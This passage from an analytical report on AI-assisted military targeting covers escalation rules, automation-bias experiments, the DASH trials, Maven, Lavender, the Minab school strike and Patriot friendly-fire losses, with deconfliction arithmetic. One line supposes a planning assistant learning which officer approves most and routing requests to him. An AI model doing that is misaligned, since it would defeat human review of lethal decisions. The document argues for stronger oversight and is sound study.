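Some launchers will still escape, because one that leaves its shelter for two minutes may be gone before an authorised person answers. A commander has a stronger case for delegating further where launchers are common and troops are exposed than on a road where nearly every flag is a false alarm.

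A commander with the right level of authority also needs a working procedure for using it. In The Cove's account, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The commander has no standard procedure for this situation and has to make up the questions on the spot.

### The escalation procedure

Any one of four events should make the assistant escalate:

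| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A new target | A person or a program proposes a vehicle that nobody has designated |
| A changed identity | The detector's label changes from "truck" to "launcher", or the reverse |
| A civilian object nearby | A bus comes within the distance that the commander has set |
| Conflicting sources | The detector reports a launcher, but a patrol reports builders |

The assistant then stops all work towards an attack, including the choice of a weapon, but it may continue to plan surveillance.

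Checking whether sources conflict cannot catch an error they all share. In 2009 Ramos had radio intercepts of enemy fighters closing in, snipers' reports of movement and confirmation from a machine-gun team. He authorised fire, the wrong location was engaged, and two Rangers were wounded. An assistant that escalated only when sources disagreed would not have referred the target to a human. Every new target therefore needs a person's decision, however well the evidence agrees. Ramos thinks AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a human.

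The person who decides needs a packet of evidence. For the truck, it might contain:

| Contents | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Raw imagery | Full video frames without the detector's box, with the marked version available separately |
| Age and origin of the data | Video from 14:02; road report from yesterday; detector updated last week |
| Evidence against | No launcher reported nearby for a month; a pipe store 3 kilometres up the road |
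| Alternatives | Get a side view, ask nation B's patrol, or wait until the truck leaves the bridge |
| Uncertainty | One overhead view; about 15 percent of such labels on this road have been right |
| Checks still to do | Collateral damage estimate and legal advice; the bridge is on the restricted list |

The imagery and times should come directly from the sensors and databases. A language model could draft a summary, but it might leave out an inconvenient detail, so the reader must be able to see the originals. If the assistant finds no evidence against the label, the packet should list where it searched. NDTV reports that some targeting experts favour automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have found the pipe store.

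The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. It also suggests five questions for the legal officer. One is whether the force can tell from evidence independent of the AI that the target is lawful. Another is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. Both questions would help at the bridge, where the only evidence so far is the detector's label.

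The assistant should send each proposed target to a person according to a table that commanders approve before the flight. It must not choose the recipient itself, because it might learn which officer says yes most often and favor that officer. The table would name a person and a deputy for each kind of target and level of expected harm. Above a set level of harm, the table could require a second person's agreement, as The Cove also suggests. If the proposed target is on the no-strike list, the request goes to whoever can change that list entry.

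On the hypothetical road, the detector would raise about 59 flags for every 1,000 vehicles, enough to overwhelm a busy commander. An imagery analyst could therefore have authority to reject flags but not to designate targets. The analyst would reject most false alarms, and commanders would see only the remaining flags.

The recipient can reject the proposal, ask for more evidence or designate the target, with restrictions if necessary. If the recipient does not answer within the time limit, the request goes to the deputy. If the deputy does not answer either, the request expires and the truck is not designated. As with flight plans, silence never counts as approval. The time limit should depend on how quickly the evidence goes out of date, which for a moving truck may be a few minutes.

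### The decision at the bridge

When the detector labels the truck a launcher at 14:02, two triggers apply. The truck is a new target, and it is on a bridge that civilians use. An analyst cannot rule out a launcher from the overhead view, so at 14:03 the packet goes to nation A's duty targeting officer, who has three minutes to answer. The officer is dealing with another incident and does not answer.

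At 14:06 the request passes to the deputy. The drone is already flying the wider orbit its crew requested, and nothing else has changed. The deputy looks at the raw frames, sees a pipe store listed in the evidence against the label, and asks for the side view. The view arrives at 14:09 and shows pipes strapped to an open trailer. The deputy rejects the proposal, and the assistant attaches the correction to the truck's track so that the next aircraft does not start with the label "launcher".

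If the side view had shown launch tubes, the deputy could have designated the truck. The assistant could then have prepared the attack options it was holding back, while trained staff estimated the collateral damage and a lawyer advised. The engagement authority would still have had to decide whether to attack, and whether to wait until the truck left the bridge.

The truck might also drive into a wood before anyone decides. American doctrine says that when sensors lose a target, staff will probably have to establish its location and identity again. So if a similar truck comes out on the far side ten minutes later, the assistant has to treat it as a new target and send a new packet.

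## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

The deputy at the bridge caught the detector's mistake by asking for a side view before deciding. A deputy who trusted the label, or who had dozens of other flags to review, might have designated the truck as a target. The protection gained by sending target decisions to humans therefore depends on how many false alarms reviewers reject.

On the invented road, the detector flags about 9 launchers and 50 other vehicles in every 1,000. If reviewers keep all the launchers and reject a fraction r of the false alarms, the share of their approvals that are right is:

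9 / (9 + 50 × (1 − r))

| False alarms rejected | False alarms approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | about 15% |
| 30% | 35 | about 20% |
| 80% | 10 | just under half |
| 98% | 1 | 90% |

Even if reviewers rejected 80 percent of the false alarms, slightly more than half of the vehicles they approved as targets would still be harmless.

Reviewers can also reject good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. If the same reviewers rejected three of the nine launchers, only 6 of their 16 approvals would be right, and three launchers could still fire. A reviewer who rejects everything shows no automation bias, so a test of human review has to measure algorithm aversion as well.

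### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

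People with a modest AI background were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. According to the statistical model, they did so 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Some of the advice was right, so these rates measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

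In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' mistakes with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below cover the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully.

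| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

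Kahn and colleagues read the last row as algorithm aversion, which would make it far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably too high. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 rounds whether or not the AI disagreed. That almost exactly matches the number in the table, so the count seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The same problem would make the rate of automation bias look too low, since cadets can't switch to a wrong answer they have already given.

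The cadets also switched more often when the source was described as better tested. The rate was 8.5 percent when the source was described as having had "extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good calibration. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an officer who responds the same way could be misled by a supplier's sales material.

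Participants in both studies gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but a Maven user sees the yellow box first, which could make the machine's answer harder to doubt. No lives depended on the answers in either study, and neither tested what happens when the software raises no alarm, as with the one launcher in ten that the detector misses.

Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next one. Ignoring a machine when it is correct can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified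 the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on whole plans in a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment, in summer 2025, with no more mistakes than people made. The next two experiments produced more detailed figures.

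| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Write full courses of action |
| Human staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

The accounts of DASH 2 differ on accuracy. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, told reporters that some of the AI's plans were not viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if people made about as many mistakes as the software, but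 subtle errors are harder for a reviewer to spot than absurd ones.

The number of plans also makes mistakes harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department mentions a case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, an officer would have to weed out about 90 bad options from every 300.

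The DASH 3 figures, which appear to strongly favour AI, come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press article. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. The company with the 97 percent score had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The published accounts give no scores for the other tools, so the comparison is between the best tool and ordinary staff under stress.

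DASH 3 also left out much of what had gone wrong in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. A tool that chose the wrong sensor for cloudy weather might not have lost points for it.

The Air Force office that develops these tools led both trials, with the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing as a partner. The wing, which specializes in measuring human performance, collected the data on operators in DASH 2, but it belongs to the service that wants the software. The published figures measure the quality of plans, not how often operators caught a bad one. Henley (2026) reports on another trial, which finished in September 2026, and again says that AI can greatly speed up the joint kill chain.

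### What Maven's speed claims count

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000. The claim comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that first tried the software in August 2020. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that test did not go especially well, but by 2022 a team of 20 could do the work. Their research centre at Georgetown University worked with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 2024 to analyse the corps' use of Maven. CSIS links the smaller team to the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024.

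The claim of a hundredfold difference in staff compares about 20 people in a targeting cell during exercises with the more than 2,000 who supported an American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not measure how many targets were wrong, and a mistake in an exercise kills nobody. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the original claim was about staff.

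A second claim is that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) attributes these numbers to the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS found a matching claim in her book on Project Maven, where an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says language models made targeting five times faster. The two claims probably have the same origin. If so, the figure comes from that official, whose agency helped run Maven.

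The 5,000 figure is the number of targets the system can process, and staff did not necessarily check or attack them all. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Taken together, the two claims would leave little time for review. If 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and shared 5,000 targets, each target would get:

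(20 × 12 × 60) / 5,000 ≈ 2.9 minutes

With 1,000 targets, each would get about 14 minutes, assuming no breaks and no other duties. The numbers come from different settings, so this is only an illustration, but one of Manson's interviews suggests how such a pace can affect review. An army targeter who was at first sceptical of the software told her that he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

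Maven's labels have not always been reliable. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do much better.

### Lavender

The most disputed review times come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used a system named Lavender to help identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was male. They also said the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. Checking that a target was male would catch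 a woman listed by mistake, but not a civilian man.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the criteria for attack.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing December 2024 reporting by the Washington Post, they say the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They may be right, but their argument does not establish how long officers spent reviewing each file. The military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could resolve the dispute, but neither side has published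 any.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders effectively decided how many errors to accept when they set the confidence level. In the invented road example, a commander could do the same by choosing how readily the detector flags a vehicle. Careful reviewers might then still pass many mistakes, because the commander had told them to accept weak evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a higher count of at least 175 dead, and Egypt Independent notes that Iranian state media reported 182.

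The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. American databases still listed the building as a military site. By about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database.

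The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by early July, more than 120 days after the strike. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, who have given different accounts of AI's role.

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". In May, Klare called AI's role unclear and described a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September report said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence.

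Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned, but it could have worked as designed and still passed on a false entry. If the officials' account is right, some staff thought the software was checking the data, while Palantir considered that the government's job.

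The pace of the campaign made this gap more dangerous. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are, and none of their members reviewed the site.

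Minab is not a simple case of automation bias, because the false entry was years old and people had missed several chances to correct it. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds with the main database would have read the same wrong description. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check other sources, such as recent commercial images or public information about the school, which operated openly.

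A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

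### The September hearing in Washington

Witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, had announced the hearing in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its subject was what military AI means for human rights and humanitarian protection.

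The officials' account of Minab supports that warning. People approved the strike, but they could not correct information they never saw, so a law that only required a human signature on every attack would not have saved the school.

A week after the hearing, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. For a planning assistant, a useful question would be how many of the software's proposals reviewers reject, and how many of those rejections turn out to be right.

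### How to strengthen review

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little research on what reduces it among targeting staff. The best-supported remedy comes from non-military research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A language model's fluent explanation of why a truck looks like a launcher could therefore make an officer's judgment worse.

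The assistant could show the reviewer the raw video, ask what the vehicle is, and reveal the detector's label only after the reviewer has answered. If the two disagreed, the reviewer would have to get another view or ask someone near the bridge before approving anything. The new evidence must not come from the source of the original error. At Minab, a second program that read the same targeting database would have confirmed the mistake.

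After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Such a tool could have flagged the school as a mistaken target if it had had access to the analyst's note or recent images. But staff had already expected Maven to do this kind of checking, and a tool that does some of it may give them more reason to stop doing their own. Like the assistant's evidence packet, the tool's screen should list where it searched and how old the sources were.

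The assistant could block approval until the reviewer types a reason. People in a hurry will paste the same sentence each time, so the form should require one piece of evidence that did not come from the detector. For a truck flagged as a launcher, "launch tubes visible from the side at 14:09" would be accepted, but "launcher, high confidence" would not. Rejections should also require a short reason, or reviewers could save time by rejecting every flag, including those on real launchers.

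**Planted test cases.** Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A force could similarly mix old false alarms, with known answers, into a reviewer's queue. If a reviewer rejected 40 of 50 planted false alarms, the estimated rejection rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points:

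1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

That is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who rejects 30 percent. The queue also needs planted launchers, to reveal reviewers who reject too much. An approved fake must never reach anyone who could attack it, so the gateway that controls plans should mark each planted case from the start and remove it as soon as the reviewer answers. Running these tests only in training would be safer still, but reviewers may behave differently when they know it is an exercise.

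If a proper review takes three minutes, one reviewer needs about three hours to check the road's 59 flags. At 20 seconds each, the same reviewer could clear them in about 20 minutes. Commanders should set the minimum review time before the operation and work out how many reviewers they need. If they have too few, they can watch fewer roads or make the detector less sensitive, although it will then miss more launchers. Flags beyond the number that reviewers can check at the minimum time should expire without approval.

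A cap is easy to defend in peacetime, but a commander with 1,000 targets to strike on the first day of a war will want to lift it. Only someone more senior than that commander should therefore be able to lift the cap, and that person should have to give a reason.

The first reviewer rejects 80 percent of the 50 false alarms, leaving 10. A second who is equally good and works independently would leave 2, so 9 of 11 approvals would be right. But a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval and relaxes might reject only 30 percent of the remaining false alarms. That would leave 7, and 9 of 16 approvals would be right. Each extra reviewer might also reject a real launcher, and takes time that nation B's patrol may not have.

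The second reviewer should therefore see the raw evidence and decide without knowing the first one's answer. It also helps if the two use different sources. One could study the drone's video while the other checked public records or accounts from people on the ground.

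## How plans are checked against the positions of friendly forces

The assistant's third constraint requires friendly-force deconfliction, a check that a planned flight or attack does not endanger one's own or allied forces. Soldiers also call it blue-force deconfliction, because military maps show friendly units in blue. Without this check, a reviewer could correctly identify a truck as a launcher and still approve an attack that kills soldiers in nation B's patrol.

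The danger runs both ways. Nation A's missile could hit the patrol, and nation B's air defences could shoot down nation A's drone.

### Where the positions come from

No single system shows every friendly unit, so a planner has to combine several. The update rates below are typical, but they vary with equipment and settings.

| Source | Who appears | How often it updates | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
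| Position trackers | Vehicles, aircraft and patrols that carry a set | Every few seconds on newer sets, every few minutes on older ones | Soldiers with no set, or whose set has lost power or signal |
| Identification friend or foe (Mode 5) | Aircraft and ships with a working transponder and current codes | When another station sends a query | Most ground troops and small drones |
| Link 16 position reports | Aircraft, ships and air-defence units with a terminal | About every 12 seconds | Most foot patrols, and anyone out of radio range |
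| Airspace control order | Planned flights, corridors and restricted areas | Daily, with changes in between | Ground troops, and aircraft that have left their planned route |
| Fire-support boundaries | Areas where ground commanders limit attacks | When a commander moves a boundary | Units that are not where the commander expected |
| NATO friendly-force feeds | Units whose countries share their positions | As often as each country's own system sends them | Units whose countries do not share |

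A position tracker finds its own location by satellite navigation and transmits it. The US Army was reportedly stepping up work on its version, Blue Force Tracking, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003). A tracker shows only its own position, so if a patrol's leader carries the only one, the last soldier in the column could be 100 metres from the dot on the map.

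In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar station or aircraft sends a coded query, and a transponder on another aircraft replies. Mode 5, the current encrypted version, can also report an aircraft's position. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little because the transponder may be broken or accidentally switched off. As the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* points out, either could be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident. At the bridge, nation B's gunners can use IFF to identify the drone as friendly, but the drone's crew cannot use it to locate the foot patrol.

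Link 16 is a military radio network on which aircraft, ships and air-defence units share what they detect. Each participant also regularly sends its own identity and position.

Orders and boundaries show where commanders expect units to be. A no-fire area forbids attacks inside it, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. A restrictive fire line separates two friendly forces that are approaching each other, and neither may fire across it without the other's agreement. A fire support coordination line lies further forward, and aircraft attacking beyond it need less detailed coordination with ground troops. If nation B drew a no-fire area around the road its patrol will use, the area would protect the patrol even if the tracker failed, but only while the patrol kept to its plan.

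The NATO standard STANAG 5527 gives friendly-position reports a common format, so that one country's map can display another's units. It does not require allies to share these reports, and some refuse.

### The check in five steps

Armed forces have fielded all these sources. No force has published a check for a planning assistant, so the design below is inferred from them. The independent checker that enforces altitude limits can also run this check, so the language model has no part in the result.

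1. **Gather.** The checker collects the latest report on each unit from every source, along with current orders and boundaries. If two systems put the patrol in different places, it keeps both.
2. **Handle old reports.** The checker widens the area around each position as the report ages. Past a limit, such as ten minutes for a foot patrol, it discards the position but moves the unit to a list of units it cannot locate.
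3. **Project movement.** Around each reported position it draws a circle that contains everywhere the unit could have gone since.
4. **Compare.** It tests the circles against the planned flight and the hazard area, which is the ground that a crash, a missile or its fragments could reach. It also compares the route with airspace orders and the range of friendly air defences.
5. **Clear, reroute or hold.** If nothing conflicts, the plan moves on. If only the route conflicts, the assistant can propose another. If a unit might be inside the hazard area, or the checker cannot locate a unit that should be nearby, the plan goes on hold.

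The second step is easy to get wrong. If a program deleted old reports, friendly forces would disappear from the map as its information got worse, and more plans would pass the check.

A new position from the patrol can end the hold. An authorised person can also decide to end it, and that decision must be logged as an override.

### The hold rule at the bridge

For an attack on a fixed point, the comparison in steps 3 to 5 comes down to one rule:

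hold when d ≤ e + vt + h

- d is the distance from the hazard to the unit's last reported position.
- e is the possible error in that position.
- v is the unit's greatest speed.
- t is the age of the report.
- h is the hazard distance, within which the attack could hurt someone.

The unit can have moved at most vt since the report, and the reported position can be wrong by up to e. The unit could therefore be as close as d − e − vt. If that distance is h or less, the attack could hit the unit.

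Suppose the side view of the truck had shown launch tubes, and the deputy had designated it as a target. Nation B's patrol last reported its position two minutes ago, 620 metres from the truck. With invented values for the rest, the check gives:

50 + (2 × 120) + 400 = 690 metres

The last reported distance, 620 metres, is less than 690, so the plan goes on hold. The crew then asks nation B for an update. The patrol answers that it is 600 metres away, and the answer is 10 seconds old when the checker runs again:

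50 + (2 × 10) + 400 = 470 metres

This time the check passes, although the patrol is 20 metres closer than before. Fresh information has shrunk the area where it could be.

With the patrol at 600 metres, the plan goes back on hold once the report is 75 seconds old, because 50 + (2 × 75) + 400 = 600. The checker should therefore measure t up to impact. If the report is 10 seconds old when the engagement authority starts to consider the plan, the decision takes 30 seconds and the missile flies for 20, the report will be 60 seconds old at impact. The required distance is then 570 metres, so the plan still passes by 30 metres. If the decision took another 20 seconds, the plan would go back on hold.

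With an older tracker that reports every five minutes, a patrol 600 metres from the target would keep the plan on hold most of the time, because the rule would require 1,050 metres just before each update.

The accuracy of the result also depends on the values people enter. A speed of 2 metres per second suits a patrol on foot. If the soldiers got into a vehicle that can travel at 15 metres per second, the required distance for the two-minute-old report would be 2,250 metres. It would be better to use walking speed only when the patrol has confirmed that it has no vehicle. Setting v to vehicle speed for every unit would put most plans near friendly troops on hold, and officers would learn to clear the holds without thinking.

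No value of e protects against a false position that looks precise. An enemy who feeds a tracker fake satellite signals can move its reported position by kilometres while the tracker still shows an error of a few metres. The checker can catch some of these false positions by comparing sources, for example when a patrol on foot seems to have covered two kilometres in a minute.

### Passing the check is not permission

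A pass means that no known friendly unit is likely to be inside the hazard area. The check does not test whether the truck is a lawful target, whether civilians are on the bridge or whether anyone has approved an attack, so the screen should avoid words such as "clear" or "safe". It could instead display "nation B patrol at least 530 metres away at 14:12:10", which is 600 metres minus the position error and the distance the patrol could walk in ten seconds.

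A map that shows no friendly units can mean that none are there or that none are reporting their positions. The checker therefore needs a list of the units that should be in the area, taken from orders and confirmed by the headquarters that sent them. If an allied nation's patrol is on the list but not on the map, the plan goes on hold. If no position reports are arriving from that nation at all, the checker should hold every attack in the area until a liaison officer confirms who is there.

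Lists of friendly positions can become outdated when plans change. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at An Nasiriyah in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators blamed several factors, including poor communications links and a battle plan that had changed as events unfolded. They concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. A checker using the original plan could have approved the attack.

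### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best official evidence on how such checks fail comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. These cases are most relevant to the return flight of nation A's drone, because they show the danger that friendly air defences pose to aircraft.

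The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Late on 22 March a Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

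Several safeguards should have prevented this, and each had a gap:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Mode 4, the encrypted IFF of the time | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A shared picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
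| The computer's classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were too broad for the threat from Iraq |
| The crew's judgment | Training had not focused on spotting false alarms |
| The return route | Its planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were and how far they could shoot |

The ground crew checked the Mode 4 transponder before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed transponders, but the aircrew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

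*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they let a friendly aircraft be mistaken for a missile and attacked. The British account is more useful to a planner because a transponder will fail sooner or later, and the other safeguards exist to protect friendly aircraft when it does.

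On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Before the flight he had written home about the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft apart over Iraq, where more than 1,000 flew each day. UPI (2003) reported that American Patriots were among his main worries.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing CENTCOM's summary, reports that one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches.

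The summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. CENTCOM did not discipline anyone.

The command centre treated two reports from the same kind of system as independent evidence. Radioing the jet or checking the day's planned flights would have tested the label in a different way.

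In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Nobody was hurt.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the losses with the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

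The same arithmetic applies here as in the example of rare launchers on a hypothetical road. Of the 11 engagements American Patriot units carried out, two, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, even though Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane because the Iraqi air force was grounded. He was right, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved either aircraft, because both crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

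The batteries operated mostly automatically. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, so an operator starts from those conclusions, as a Maven user does.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how Patriot crews came to rely on the system's automation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, joined the project after a general complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews trained with drills that rewarded speed and did not cover the test findings. Hawley warns against putting too much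 blame on the operators, who mostly did what the Army had taught them.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem further back, to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. That fits Hawley's account, since users who knew about the misclassifications could have demanded a fix or at least an on-screen warning.

It is unclear how long the crew that fired on the Tornado had to decide. The British inquiry says it had about one minute, and that if it had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. If the British figure is right, the crew had time to ask someone, but its weak communications made that hard.

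### What changed after 2003

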